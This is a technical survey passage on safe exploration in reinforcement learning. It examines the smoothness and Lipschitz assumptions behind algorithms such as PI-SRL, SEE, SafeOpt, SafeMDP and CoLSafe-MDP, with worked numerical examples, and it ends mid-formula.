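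Zero crashes in 50,000 episodes is a strong result for that simulator and that baseline. With a baseline that occasionally crashed, PR-SRL had some failures, though far fewer than PI-SRL. The gradual curve still depends only on the distance to the nearest stored state. On the line with the ledge, a robot at 1.05 m is 0.05 m from a fall and 0.15 m from the nearest stored state. With $k = 6$, it calls the baseline there in just under 5% of steps. The curve does little when the danger is inside the threshold, though it helps when there is some room between the known region and the danger.

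Both algorithms are now mainly of historical interest, as clear early attempts to base safety on distance alone. García and Fernández left physical tests of both PI-SRL and PR-SRL to future work. In *Teaching a humanoid robot to walk faster through Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Shafie (2020) ran PR-SRL on a real NAO, a small humanoid robot, with a preconfigured gait as the baseline. The robot learned to walk faster than that gait allowed, and it learned much faster and fell less often than with the algorithms they compared. It still fell, but it could evidently carry on afterwards, since they counted falls over the course of learning. This makes the test more forgiving than one on a real helicopter would be.

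## The assumption that similar actions in similar states have similar effects

PI-SRL applies an action stored for one state to every nearby state, adding noise to the action. García and Fernández justify this with two assumptions: nearby states have similar optimal actions, and similar actions in similar states tend to have similar effects. They say a task must satisfy both, but concede that the second requires the system's dynamics to be somewhat smooth, which is not the case in some environments.

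This assumption neither implies nor follows from the assumption that similar states have similar best actions. Braking may be the best action everywhere near the edge of a table with a wet patch, although it stops the robot within one centimetre on the dry surface and within ten on the wet one. Conversely, when an obstacle is ahead, the best action may be to steer left from one position and right from another nearby, although each action has similar effects in both positions.

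### Nearby states with opposite best actions

Suppose a post 20 centimetres wide stands between the robot and its dock. The robot, treated as a point, can shift sideways by at most 12 centimetres before it reaches the post. Its memory contains one case, in which it started 1 centimetre left of the post's centre line and shifted 12 centimetres left. This put it 13 centimetres left of the line, so it cleared the post by 3 centimetres.

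Suppose the robot approaches 3 centimetres right of centre. With a threshold of 5 centimetres, this state counts as known because the stored state is 4 centimetres away. The robot copies the stored action, ends up 9 centimetres left of centre and hits the post. Shifting right would have taken it safely past. The dynamics are perfectly smooth, since the same action moves both starting points by the same amount and keeps them 4 centimetres apart. However, the best action changes abruptly from full left to full right between the two states.

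The car-parking task has an obstacle of this kind, and in one high-risk run the memory temporarily held routes around both sides of it. García and Fernández conclude that PI-SRL copes with such sharp changes. Using only the nearest case probably helps, because averaging a left turn and a right turn would send the car straight ahead. But the setting that produced the new route also caused many collisions, and the published results don't separate collisions where the routes split from the rest.

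In their tasks, García and Fernández count an action as optimal only if it never leads to an error state, so the assumption about optimal actions is also an assumption about safety.

How often should one expect it to hold? Rachelson and Lagoudakis, in *On the locality of action domination in sequential decision making*, start from the observation that good policies for most problems have a significant amount of structure. A short calculation shows when a best action carries over to its neighbours. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. If the best action leads the runner-up by $\Delta$, and no action's $Q$ changes by more than $L_Q$ per unit of distance, then the best action stays best within a radius of

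$$\frac{\Delta}{2L_Q}.$$

With a lead of 2 points and an $L_Q$ of 10 points per metre, the radius is 10 centimetres. On the centre line in front of the post, left and right are equally good, so the lead, and therefore the radius, is zero.

Smooth dynamics help to bound $L_Q$ but don't remove ties. *DeepMDP* (2019) proves that if rewards change by at most $K_R$ and transitions by at most $K_P$ per unit of distance, the values of the optimal policy change by at most $K_R/(1-\gamma K_P)$. The optimal action may still change abruptly, because the result only limits changes in value. The bound is also sensitive to the discount factor $\gamma$. With $K_P = 1.1$, it is $100K_R$ when $\gamma = 0.9$, but when $\gamma = 0.95$ the denominator is negative and there is no bound. A sudden penalty for touching the post also violates the condition on rewards.

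### Danger belongs to the pair of state and action

PI-SRL's risk function takes only a state as input, but whether the robot is damaged also depends on the action it takes. Even when the robot is exactly in a stored state, memory contains one action for that state, and the noise makes it take a different one that it may never have tried there.

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, label the state-action pair instead, because a state can have both acceptable and unacceptable actions. The difference can be sharp in one of their test systems, where an object on a line has a position between −20 and 20 and a velocity between −15 and 15. At each step, the position changes by the velocity, and the controller changes the velocity by a whole number from −2 to 2.

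Take position 20 and velocity −11. If the controller brakes by 2 at every step, the object travels $11+9+7+5+3+1 = 36$ units and turns round at −16. If it brakes by 1 in the first step and by 2 from then on, the object travels $11+10+8+6+4+2 = 41$ units and ends at −21, one unit outside the permitted range. The state is the same and the two actions are neighbours, but only full braking is safe. (Yang and colleagues illustrate the point with position 20 and velocity −15. By their own equations, even full braking from there overshoots the far end.)

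The two actions have similar effects, since the velocities differ by only 1 after one step. So the assumption about effects can be true even when an untested action is fatal. Similar effects protect the robot only if the stored action leaves a safety margin, and arguing that an untested action is safe requires comparing that margin with the largest possible difference in effects.

### The Lipschitz condition

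"Similar" becomes usable once it has a number attached. Write $f(s,a)$ for the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and assume for now that chance plays no part. The dynamics are Lipschitz with constant $L$ if, for all pairs,

$$d\big(f(s_1,a_1),\, f(s_2,a_2)\big) \;\le\; L\, d\big((s_1,a_1),(s_2,a_2)\big).$$

Two state-action pairs that are 1 centimetre apart then lead to states at most $L$ centimetres apart. Yang and colleagues use this version, with Euclidean distance for both the pairs and the resulting states.

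For the robot on a line with a ledge at 1.1 metres, the next position is the present position plus the movement, and $L$ is $\sqrt{2}$. In one stored case, the robot stayed still at 0.9 metres, which is 0.2 metres from the ledge. Any state-action pair closer than $0.2/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.14$ metres to the stored pair is therefore certain to keep the robot short of the ledge for the next step. A larger limit would not guarantee this, because a robot at 1.0 metres that moves forward 0.1 metres reaches the ledge. In the same example, PI-SRL used a threshold of 0.45 metres for the state alone and did not limit the change of action.

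Several papers use weaker or more local forms of the condition, which support different conclusions. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) defines a constant that is "uniform" over actions, meaning that it compares two states under the same action and takes the worst case over all actions. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) uses the same definition. *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors* (2018) also assumes smoothness only in the state, with a finite set of actions, and calls assumptions of this type standard for continuous state spaces. These versions are enough for an agent that repeats stored actions exactly, but they put no limit on what happens when PI-SRL perturbs an action.

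*Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) divides the state space into finitely many regions and requires the value function to be Lipschitz only inside each one, so it can jump at the borders. The algorithm compares a state only with samples from the same region. It can also use a separate Lipschitz constant for each state, as long as all the constants stay below a common bound. This suits a table with an edge much better than one global constant does, but someone has to supply the borders and the local constants.

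A policy can bring in jumps of its own. On the line with the ledge, the copied action switches at 0.65 from driving half a metre to staying put, so robots at 0.64 and 0.66 end up at 1.14 and 0.66. A gap of 2 centimetres has become 48, a factor of 24, in a system whose dynamics have a constant of only $\sqrt{2}$. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has a bound on the error in predicted returns that makes this dependence explicit. For policies with Gaussian noise, the bound contains the factor

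$$1 + L_\mu + L_\Sigma\sqrt{m},$$

where $L_\mu$ limits how fast the average action changes from state to state, $L_\Sigma$ does the same for the spread of the noise, and $m$ is the number of action variables. For a nearest-neighbour policy no finite $L_\mu$ exists, so the bound gives no information.

It therefore matters which function an author assumes to be smooth:

| Inference | What has to be smooth |
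|---|---|
| An untried action in a known state leads close to where the stored action led | The dynamics, in state and action together |
| An unmeasured state is nearly as safe as its measured neighbour | The safety function, which gives each state a number that must stay above a threshold |
| The action stored for one state also suits its neighbour | The best action as a function of the state |
| Two runs that start close together stay close under the same policy | The dynamics and the policy |

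To predict whether an untried action is safe, an agent needs both smooth dynamics, to estimate where the action leads, and a smooth safety function, to estimate whether the resulting state is safe. Their constants multiply, by what Asadi and colleagues call the composition lemma. If the next state can shift by 2 centimetres for each centimetre of difference between two state-action pairs, and safety can drop by 3 points for each centimetre the state shifts, the safety of the next state can drop by 6 points for each centimetre of difference between the pairs.

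### What "tend to" leaves open

García and Fernández write that similar actions *tend* to have similar effects, which allows exceptions. Their formal version is much stricter. It requires practically zero distance between all the states that can follow an action, and between all those that can follow similar state-action pairs. This rules out a wheel that grips 999 times and slips badly once, which the informal version allows.

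When outcomes are random, the condition has to compare probability distributions, and what it guarantees depends on how it compares them. Asadi and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance. If one distribution is a heap of sand to be rearranged into the other, this is the smallest possible average distance that the sand has to travel. They argue for it with a system that moves each state by $c_1$ in a random direction along a line, and a model that moves it by $c_2$ instead. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ differ slightly, the model is clearly a good one, and the Wasserstein distance is small, at $|c_1 - c_2|$. But if the two distributions don't overlap, total variation (half the summed difference between the probabilities) is at its maximum of 1, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure, is infinite.

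This argument is convincing for predicting average returns, but an average can hide the rare failures that matter for safety. Suppose there is a ledge at 1.1 metres and one action always leaves the robot at 0.9 metres. A similar action does the same 999 times out of 1,000, but once carries the robot a metre farther, over the ledge. The Wasserstein distance between the two outcome distributions is 1 millimetre, so the effects count as nearly identical, although only the second action can destroy the robot.

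The condition still gives some protection. If the stored outcome is certain to leave a margin $m$ and the Wasserstein distance is at most $w$, the probability of crossing the margin is at most $w/m$. In this example that is 0.001/0.2, or half a percent per step, so a robot that acts ten times a second could meet the condition and still fall every twenty seconds on average. Using total variation instead would directly limit the change in the probability of a fall, here to one in a thousand. But total variation treats two certain outcomes a millimetre apart as completely different, so smooth motion over a table would fail the test.

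Asadi and colleagues also describe a stronger condition, called a Lipschitz model class. It treats chance as a random choice among deterministic functions, with probabilities that depend on the action but not on the state, and requires every function to be Lipschitz, however rarely it occurs. For a helicopter, each function could represent a particular gust of wind. Two helicopters that start close together and meet the same gust stay close together. This rules out a rare slip that affects one state but not a nearby one, but still allows a rare gust that brings both helicopters down, so the agent still needs to know how bad the gusts can get.

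### How errors grow over time

A Lipschitz constant applies to a single step. Suppose two robots start 0.01 apart and carry out the same sequence of actions. After one step they are at most $0.01L$ apart, after two at most $0.01L^2$, and after $n$ steps at most $0.01L^n$. With $L = 1.1$ the bound doubles about every seven steps and reaches

$$0.01 \times 1.1^{50} \approx 1.17$$

after 50 steps. At ten steps a second that takes five seconds. If the unit is a metre, the robots start a centimetre apart and could finish more than a metre apart, although no single step increased the gap by more than 10%.

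An agent that plans with a learned model is worse off, because the model adds a new error at each step. Asadi and colleagues prove that if every one-step prediction is within $\Delta$ of the truth in Wasserstein distance, the $n$-step error is at most

$$\Delta\,(1 + \bar K + \bar K^2 + \dots + \bar K^{\,n-1}),$$

where $\bar K$ is the smaller of the model's constant and the real system's. The proof adds one step at a time. The existing error grows by a factor of at most $\bar K$, and the new prediction contributes at most another $\Delta$.

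| Constant | Initial gap of 0.01, bound after 50 steps | New error of 0.01 at every step, bound after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00005 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 1.17 | 11.6 |

These are worst cases, and many systems stay far below them. But the bound is tight for deterministic linear models, so improving it requires more assumptions about the system. If the constant is below 1, old errors fade and the total error stays bounded however long the run, but if it is above 1, the total grows exponentially. At a constant of 1.1, a model that is ten times more accurate takes only about 24 more steps to reach the same total error.

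The calculation fixes the actions in advance. A controller that reacts to its errors can do much better, because it can bring the robots back together even where the dynamics alone would drive them apart. This is probably why a good copy of a helicopter controller can hover for 6,000 steps. The evidence for safety therefore depends on both the dynamics and the controller, and must be gathered again if the controller changes.

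### Can a safe region grow without such an assumption?

Yang and colleagues observe that nearly all methods for safe exploration assume some kind of continuity, and that earlier authors justified the assumption only intuitively. They set out to prove that it is necessary.

The system has no randomness, and the agent may start anywhere but can't stop a run to avoid an accident. The agent has an "uncertain model", which lists the possible next states for every state-action pair. The model is calibrated in a strict sense if the true next state is always on the list. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs whose states all satisfy the safety constraint. Every next state listed for a pair in the zone must also appear in the zone with at least one action. An agent that starts in the zone can therefore stay there forever, even if the worst listed next state always occurs. Here, a "known"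 state-action pair is one certified as safe.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. The agent acts only inside a feasible zone, so all its data come from inside.
2. The agent already uses the largest zone that its present model permits. To get a larger one, it needs a different model.
3. For at least one pair outside the zone, the new model must rule out a next state that the old model allowed.
4. Data from inside the zone must therefore rule out possibilities outside it.
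5. This can happen only if the environment has some form of continuity.

The third step is a theorem. If the new model permits a larger zone, the old model must have listed some next state that the new one excludes. For the added pairs, the new model lists only next states within the larger zone. If the old model had done the same, the larger zone would have been feasible under the old model too, and the old zone would not have been the largest.

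The fourth step follows if the agent learns only from transitions it has made. It would not follow for a robot with a camera that detects a wet patch from a distance, because the robot would have data about state-action pairs it has never tried.

Yang and colleagues assert the fifth step without proving it, and as stated it claims too much. The argument establishes only that the outcomes of different pairs must be related. If the agent has a separate list of possible outcomes for each pair, and every combination of items from the lists could be the truth, then observing the outcome of one pair leaves all the other lists unchanged, and the zone never grows. Continuity is one structure that can connect the lists, but there are others.

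On a floor with rubber and steel tiles, the dynamics change abruptly at every border between the two materials. A robot that has a map of the tiles but doesn't know how well its wheels grip either material can still learn what to expect on all of them from a few careful moves on one tile of each kind. Yang and colleagues give another example when they suggest building the first model from a range of possible masses or friction coefficients. An agent that works out its mass inside the zone can shorten its lists everywhere without using a Lipschitz constant. Some later methods use analogies between states for the same purpose.

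### The SEE algorithm

Yang and colleagues assume the Lipschitz condition and use it to build an algorithm called safe equilibrium exploration (SEE). SEE alternates between computing the largest feasible zone for the current model and using data from that zone to shorten the model's lists.

To find the zone, SEE assigns each pair the number $\gamma^N$, where $\gamma$ is a factor below 1 and $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation, assuming the worst listed outcomes and the best available actions. A pair already in violation gets 1, and a pair from which the agent can avoid violations forever gets 0. SEE computes these numbers by going through all pairs repeatedly until nothing changes, and the pairs with 0 form the zone.

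The model then improves in two ways. For state-action pairs inside the zone, the agent observes the true next state and deletes every other outcome from the list. For pairs outside the zone, SEE deletes any outcome that is incompatible with the Lipschitz condition. For example, if an outside pair is at distance 1 from an observed pair and $L = 1.73$, its next state must lie within 1.73 of the observed next state, so SEE can delete any outcome farther away.

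Finding every outcome that SEE could delete is hard. Yang and colleagues draw a graph with one point for each combination of a pair and an outcome on its list. They join two points if they belong to different pairs and are compatible under the Lipschitz condition. A complete candidate for the true dynamics is a clique of size $N$, meaning a set of points, one for each of the $N$ pairs, that are all joined to one another. An outcome may stay on its list only if its point belongs to such a clique.

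Deciding whether a graph contains a clique of a given size is NP-complete, and nobody has found a fast general method for it. Yang and colleagues know of no fast method for their particular graphs either, though they don't show that these are as hard as arbitrary ones. SEE uses a simpler test, which deletes an outcome if some other pair has no outcome left that is compatible with it. This test never deletes an outcome that the full test would keep, but it may leave too many on the lists, which makes the zone smaller than necessary but no less safe. With at most $M$ outcomes per list, the running time grows as $N^3M^3$.

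Because the zone never shrinks and the lists never grow, the process must stop on a finite grid. Yang and colleagues call this an equilibrium, in which the zone is the largest the model allows and the model is the best that can be learned from data in the zone. Other pairs may be safe in reality, but the agent can't reach them safely without stronger assumptions.

They tested SEE on three simulated systems and report no violations.

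| System | State-action pairs | Rounds to equilibrium | Share of the truly feasible zone found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object on a line | 6,355 | 8 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 3,087 | 14 | 52% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 35,805 | 10 | 96% |

For the pendulum, Yang and colleagues can't say how much of the shortfall is unavoidable and how much comes from the simpler test.

The result depends heavily on the safe seed. For the object on a line, the agent began with exact knowledge of the dynamics in a small area around the centre. Without that knowledge, it found 0.04% of the feasible zone. In all three tasks, the initial lists also consisted of the states around the *true* next state, which a designer could arrange only by already knowing the dynamics. Yang and colleagues propose using offline data or physical models instead, but these experiments don't test whether that works.

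The choice of $L$ matters just as much. The true constant for the object on a line is $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. With $L = 1.9$ the agent still found the whole feasible zone, in 10 rounds instead of 8. With $L = 2$ it found only 1.08% of the zone, so an overestimate of about 15% stopped exploration almost at once. The drop is probably so sudden because the states lie on a grid with whole-number coordinates. For neighbouring pairs, a limit of 1.9 excludes outcomes at distance 2, while a limit of 2 allows them all. The pendulum was similarly sensitive, and raising $L$ from 3 to 4 reduced the share found from 52% to 8.6%.

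### Continuity with an unknown constant

An underestimate is worse, because SEE can then delete the true outcome from a list and certify an action that leads to an accident. If we know only that the dynamics are Lipschitz with *some* constant, no finite set of data can rule out any outcome for an untested pair, since a large enough constant makes every outcome possible. Suppose the robot has tested an action at every centimetre along a stretch of table, and it moved the robot forward by the same amount each time. Halfway between two tests, the robot is half a centimetre from the nearest one, so a constant of about 200 would allow the same action to throw it a metre off course. Even complete data from inside a zone would determine no untested outcomes except those on its border, and wouldn't be enough to certify any step beyond it.

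The usefulness of the assumption therefore depends on the value of $L$, which data can't fully determine. If two observed pairs are 1 apart and their outcomes are 3 apart, then $L$ is at least 3, but no number of such observations can prove that it isn't 30 somewhere the agent hasn't been. Yang and colleagues suggest estimating $L$ statistically by taking the steepest slope in each of many batches of data, fitting an extreme value distribution to those slopes, and using the distribution's end point as the estimate. This is reasonable if the data cover the places where the agent will act. Data from the dry middle of a table would give a low and very consistent estimate, whatever the surface is like near the edge.

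They advise starting with a high value of $L$ and lowering it until the algorithm finds a reasonable solution, but never below the true constant. However, the zone keeps growing as $L$ falls, whether $L$ is above or below the true constant. If the steep part of the dynamics lies outside the zone, the first sign that $L$ is too low may be an accident. This is a real possibility on a physical robot, because contact and friction can abruptly change an action's effect.

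## Certifying unvisited states as safe from measurements at visited ones

SEE has to learn where actions lead. Another family of methods assumes this is given and learns which states are safe. The usual example is a planetary rover that can tell which square of ground a move will take it to, but doesn't know in advance how steep that square is. In these methods, a "known" state is one that has been certified safe.

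### The certificate and its radius

The safety function $g$ gives each state a number, and a state is safe if that number is at least the threshold $h$. Suppose the agent has measured $g$ at a state $s'$ and is confident that the true value there is no lower than $l(s')$. If $g$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$, it can fall by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so at any other state $s$

$$g(s) \;\ge\; g(s') - L\,d(s,s') \;\ge\; l(s') - L\,d(s,s').$$

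The first step is the Lipschitz condition, and the second replaces the true value at $s'$, which the agent doesn't know, with its lower bound. The state $s$ is therefore safe whenever

$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h.$$

Solving for the distance shows that a measurement at $s'$ certifies every state within $(l(s')-h)/L$ of $s'$ as safe. With $h = 0$, $l(s') = 0.5$ and $L = 2$ per metre, this distance is 0.25 metres.

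In PI-SRL, every stored state had the same radius $\theta$. Here the radius depends on how safe the centre is, and a state that only just meets the threshold certifies only itself. If the robot is at 0.9 metres, the ledge is at 1.1, and $g$ is the robot's distance from the ledge, then $L$ is 1 and the certificate reaches 0.2 metres ahead, exactly to the ledge, whereas PI-SRL's known region extended a quarter of a metre beyond it. But the robot now needs a sensor that measures how safe a place is while the place is still safe. A record of falls is not enough, because it jumps from "no fall" to "fall" at the edge, and no finite $L$ allows a jump.

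The agent can't extend the region by applying the rule repeatedly to the same measurement. If it certifies $s$ from $s'$ and then, without measuring at $s$, tries to certify $s''$ from $s$, the bound it gets is $l(s') - L\,d(s',s) - L\,d(s,s'')$. By the triangle inequality, this is never better than the bound from certifying $s''$ directly from $s'$. To extend the region, the agent has to travel to a newly certified state and measure there. If the robot in the first example drives 0.2 metres and finds a lower bound of 0.6, it can certify another 0.3 metres from its new position.

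### When L is wrong

Suppose the designer assumed $L = 2$ but the true constant is 5. A state 0.25 metres away may then have a value as low as $0.5 - 5 \times 0.25 = -0.75$, well below the threshold, even though the agent has certified it as safe. The agent cannot detect the mistake from the measurement at $s'$.

| Assumed $L$ (per metre) | Certified radius | Lowest possible value at that radius if the true constant is 5 |
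|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 m | −0.75 |
| 5 | 0.10 m | 0 |
| 10 | 0.05 m | 0.25 |

Overestimating $L$ is safe, but as with SEE it can stop exploration. With $L = 10$ on a grid of 10-centimetre squares, the nearest neighbour is outside the 5-centimetre radius. To reach it, the agent would need a lower bound of 1.0. More measurements can only bring the bound closer to the true value, so if the true value is 0.6 throughout the starting area, the agent never leaves. On a 4-centimetre grid it could leave, but it would have to measure at many more states. The algorithms below take $L$ as an input, and whether anyone can know it for a physical robot is a separate problem.

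### Gaussian processes

Sensors are noisy, so the agent also needs a way to calculate $l(s')$. Most of these methods use a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. A kernel $k(s,s')$ specifies how strongly the values at two states are correlated, and usually gets smaller as the states get farther apart. With a prior mean of zero, $t$ measurements collected in a vector $\mathbf{y}$, and sensor noise of standard deviation $\sigma_n$, the prediction at $s$ and its variance are

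$$\mu_t(s) = \mathbf{k}^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma_t^2(s) = k(s,s) - \mathbf{k}^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}.$$

The vector $\mathbf{k}$ contains the kernel values between $s$ and each measured state, the matrix $K$ contains the kernel values between the measured states, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

For a single measurement of 1.0, with noise of 0.1 and the kernel $e^{-d^2/2}$ (where $d$ is the distance in metres), the formulas give:

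| Distance from the measurement | Prediction | Standard deviation | Prediction minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 m | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 m | 0.87 | 0.48 | −0.08 |
| 1 m | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.99 |
| 3 m | 0.01 | 1.00 | −1.99 |

Far from the data, the model returns to its prior, with a prediction near zero and full uncertainty. If the agent uses the last column as its lower bound and $h$ is 0, it can certify states up to just under half a metre away without using $L$. The kernel still contains the smoothness assumption. Stretching the kernel by a factor of two would double that distance, whatever the ground is actually like.

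### SafeOpt: testing any certified input

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, use a Gaussian process and the Lipschitz rule together. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, chooses from a finite list of inputs, such as controller settings or medical treatments, and receives a noisy score for each one it tries. It looks for the highest score, but every input it tries must score at least $h$. It starts from a safe seed, a set of inputs that somebody has already established as safe. Without the seed, it would have no basis for its first choice. Each round then goes as follows:

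1. For every input, SafeOpt computes the interval $\mu \pm \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma$ and intersects it with all earlier intervals for that input. The lower end $l$ can therefore never fall, and the upper end $u$ can never rise.
2. It adds every input that the Lipschitz rule certifies from an input already in the safe set.
3. Within the safe set, it identifies the inputs that might have the highest score. It also identifies "expanders", which would certify something new if their true value were as high as $u$.
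4. It tests whichever of these inputs has the widest interval.

A seed input begins with a lower bound of exactly $h$, so it certifies only itself until SafeOpt tests it. Because of the intersections, certified inputs stay certified. This is convenient for the proof, but if an interval ever misses the true value, SafeOpt cannot withdraw a certificate based on it. The factor $\beta_t$ must therefore be large enough for all the intervals to be right in every round. Sui and colleagues use

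$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta),$$

where $B$ limits how rough the function can be by the kernel's standards and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements can provide. The theorem guarantees that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every tested input is safe, and after a finite number of rounds SafeOpt has found an input within $\varepsilon$ of the best one it could reach. The failure probability $\delta$ covers the whole run. With $\delta = 0.05$, up to one run in twenty may include an unsafe test.

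The set of inputs that SafeOpt could reach starts as the seed. Each step adds every input that the Lipschitz rule would certify as safe if the scores of all inputs already in the set were known to within $\varepsilon$. The steps repeat until they add nothing new. SafeOpt's result is near-optimal within this reachable set, but there may be better inputs outside it.

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on 100 random functions that matched its assumptions, using 100 different seeds for each. SafeOpt very rarely chose an input whose value was below the threshold. They also tested it on film ratings and on recordings of muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries. A film counted as "unsafe" for a user who rated it below the average of all ratings. SafeOpt made very few unsafe recommendations, while a standard algorithm without the safety constraint soon recommended an unsafe film.

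They mention a variant that also certifies an input if the Gaussian process's own lower bound is above $h$. They add that in practice one can set $L = \infty$ and rely on those bounds alone. The user then doesn't have to supply a value for $L$. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises most existing methods for adding a critical setting of this kind and for requiring a discretised domain. It proposes a criterion that works directly from the Gaussian process.

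SafeOpt can test any certified input next, however far it is from the last one. This suits controller tuning, because an engineer can land a drone and load new settings before the next flight. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses SafeOpt to tune a drone's controller, starting from safe settings.

### SafeMDP: travelling to the next measurement

A rover has to drive to the next place it will measure, so every state on the way must be safe too. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adds this requirement to SafeOpt's approach. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, lets the rover enter a state only if the state is certified safe, the rover can reach it in one step from the previous safe set, and the rover can return to that set through certified states. SafeMDP then picks the expander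 with the widest interval and sends the rover there by the shortest path through certified states.

The set-up is restrictive. There are finitely many states, and the agent knows in advance the single outcome of each action, so only the safety function is uncertain. The seed must be safe, and the agent must be able to get from any state in it to any other without leaving it. The seed can be a single state if the agent can stay there. To handle cases where safety also depends on the action, Turchetta and colleagues insert an artificial state for each action, between the state where the agent takes it and the state it leads to, and measure safety there.

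The SafeMDP theorem covers safety and completeness. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every state along the agent's path is safe. The proof starts with the seed, which is safe by assumption, and applies the inequality from the beginning of this discussion each time the agent adds a state. For completeness, let $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$ be the states the agent could eventually certify, reach and return from, starting at the seed $S_0$, if it learned the safety of each certified state to within $\varepsilon$. After a limited number of measurements, SafeMDP's safe set contains all of $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$ and nothing outside $\bar R_0(S_0)$. The limit applies to measurements, and the rover may need many moves between them.

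This is the largest set that an algorithm can certify if it generalises with the Lipschitz rule alone. Turchetta and colleagues call it the largest set that any algorithm could certify, but a Gaussian process can sometimes go further. It uses several measurements at once and stronger assumptions about the shape of the function, so its lower bound can be above $h$ at states that the Lipschitz rule cannot certify.

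SafeMDP was tested on a digital model of 120 by 70 metres of Martian terrain, divided into one-metre squares. The simulated rover could move up, down, left or right and climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, a rise of about 58 centimetres per metre. The threshold was stricter, at 25 degrees, or about 47 centimetres per metre. The Gaussian process modelled height, and the safety of a move depended on the difference in height between two squares, so the rover might be able to drive down a slope safely but not back up.

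The map contained a hill too steep to climb and a crater the rover could not leave. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. A version that ignored the need to be able to return got stuck quickly. One that ignored the safety threshold crossed the rim of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. Random exploration also attempted an unsafe move. A version without expanders stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

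This comparison shows why a rover needs both the safety test and the return test. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, which doesn't cover the algorithm Turchetta and colleagues ran. They certified moves directly from the Gaussian process's lower bounds and used $L$ only to select expanders. They also fixed $\beta_t$ at 2, which gives an interval of about 1.4 standard deviations on each side. With $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem's formula would give more than 360 standard deviations after 100 measurements, even if $\gamma_t$ were only 1. They say they wanted to show that less conservative settings can be safe in practice, and that their choice aims at safety in each iteration, not over the whole run. They also had to tune the model's settings to get both safety and good exploration, which is easier with stored terrain data than with a rover already on Mars.

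### CoLSafe-MDP: a cheaper estimate

The standard way to compute a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements take about a thousand times as long. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace it with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average of nearby measurements. Their algorithm is called CoLSafe-MDP. For measurements $y_1, \dots, y_t$ at states $s_1, \dots, s_t$, the estimate at $s$ is

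$$\hat g_t(s) = \frac{\sum_\tau K_\lambda(s,s_\tau)\,y_\tau}{\kappa_t(s)}, \qquad \kappa_t(s) = \sum_\tau K_\lambda(s,s_\tau).$$

The weight $K_\lambda$ is zero beyond a distance $\lambda$, called the bandwidth. In the experiments, all measurements within $\lambda$ have equal weight, so the estimate is their average. On a finite grid, the agent can keep running totals for every state, and a new measurement changes only the totals for states within $\lambda$ of it. An update therefore takes the same time however many measurements came before.

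With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate at every state and time step is within

$$b_t(s) = L\lambda + \frac{\sigma_n}{m}\sqrt{(1+m)\left(\ln(1+m) + 2\ln\frac{2|\mathcal S|}{\delta}\right)}$$

of the truth. Here $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, and $m$ is the number of measurements so far within $\lambda$ of $s$, each with a weight of 1. If there are none, the bound is infinite.

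The first term bounds the error from averaging measurements taken at other states. Each of those states is at most $\lambda$ away, so its true value differs from $g(s)$ by at most $L\lambda$, and so does the average of their true values. The second term accounts for sensor noise, which averages out as measurements accumulate. More data do not remove the first error. If every measurement comes from a state at distance $\lambda$ that is safer by $L\lambda$, the estimate will still overstate the safety of $s$ by about $L\lambda$ after a million measurements.

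For their settings on a 20 × 20 grid ($L = 0.08$, $\lambda = 1$, noise of 0.04 and $\delta = 0.05$), the bound is about 0.33 after one nearby measurement, 0.14 after ten, 0.10 after a hundred and 0.087 after a thousand, and it never falls to 0.08. If neighbouring squares are one unit apart, certifying a neighbour requires another 0.08 of margin. So even when the estimate is exactly right and the noise has averaged out, the agent can't certify a neighbour from a state that is less than 0.16 above the threshold. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces the required margin, but then fewer measurements contribute to each estimate.

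The effect appears in CoLSafe, an earlier algorithm that chooses inputs without having to travel between states. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoLSafe, which replaces SafeOpt's Gaussian process with the same kind of estimator. On a simulated robot arm, CoLSafe stopped expanding its safe set after about 60 rounds, while SafeOpt continued and ended with a larger one. But in the last of 410 rounds, SafeOpt took about an hour to suggest the next input, compared with 12.3 seconds for CoLSafe. CoLSafe also tuned a real seven-jointed arm without any failures, starting from the manufacturer's controller settings.

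**Pessimistic and optimistic sets.** CoLSafe-MDP follows the structure of SNO-MDP, an algorithm from Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Both first explore to find out what is safe and then collect reward inside the certified region. They keep two sets of states:

$$S_t^- = \{s : l_t(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h \text{ for some } s' \in \mathcal X_{t-1}^-\},$$
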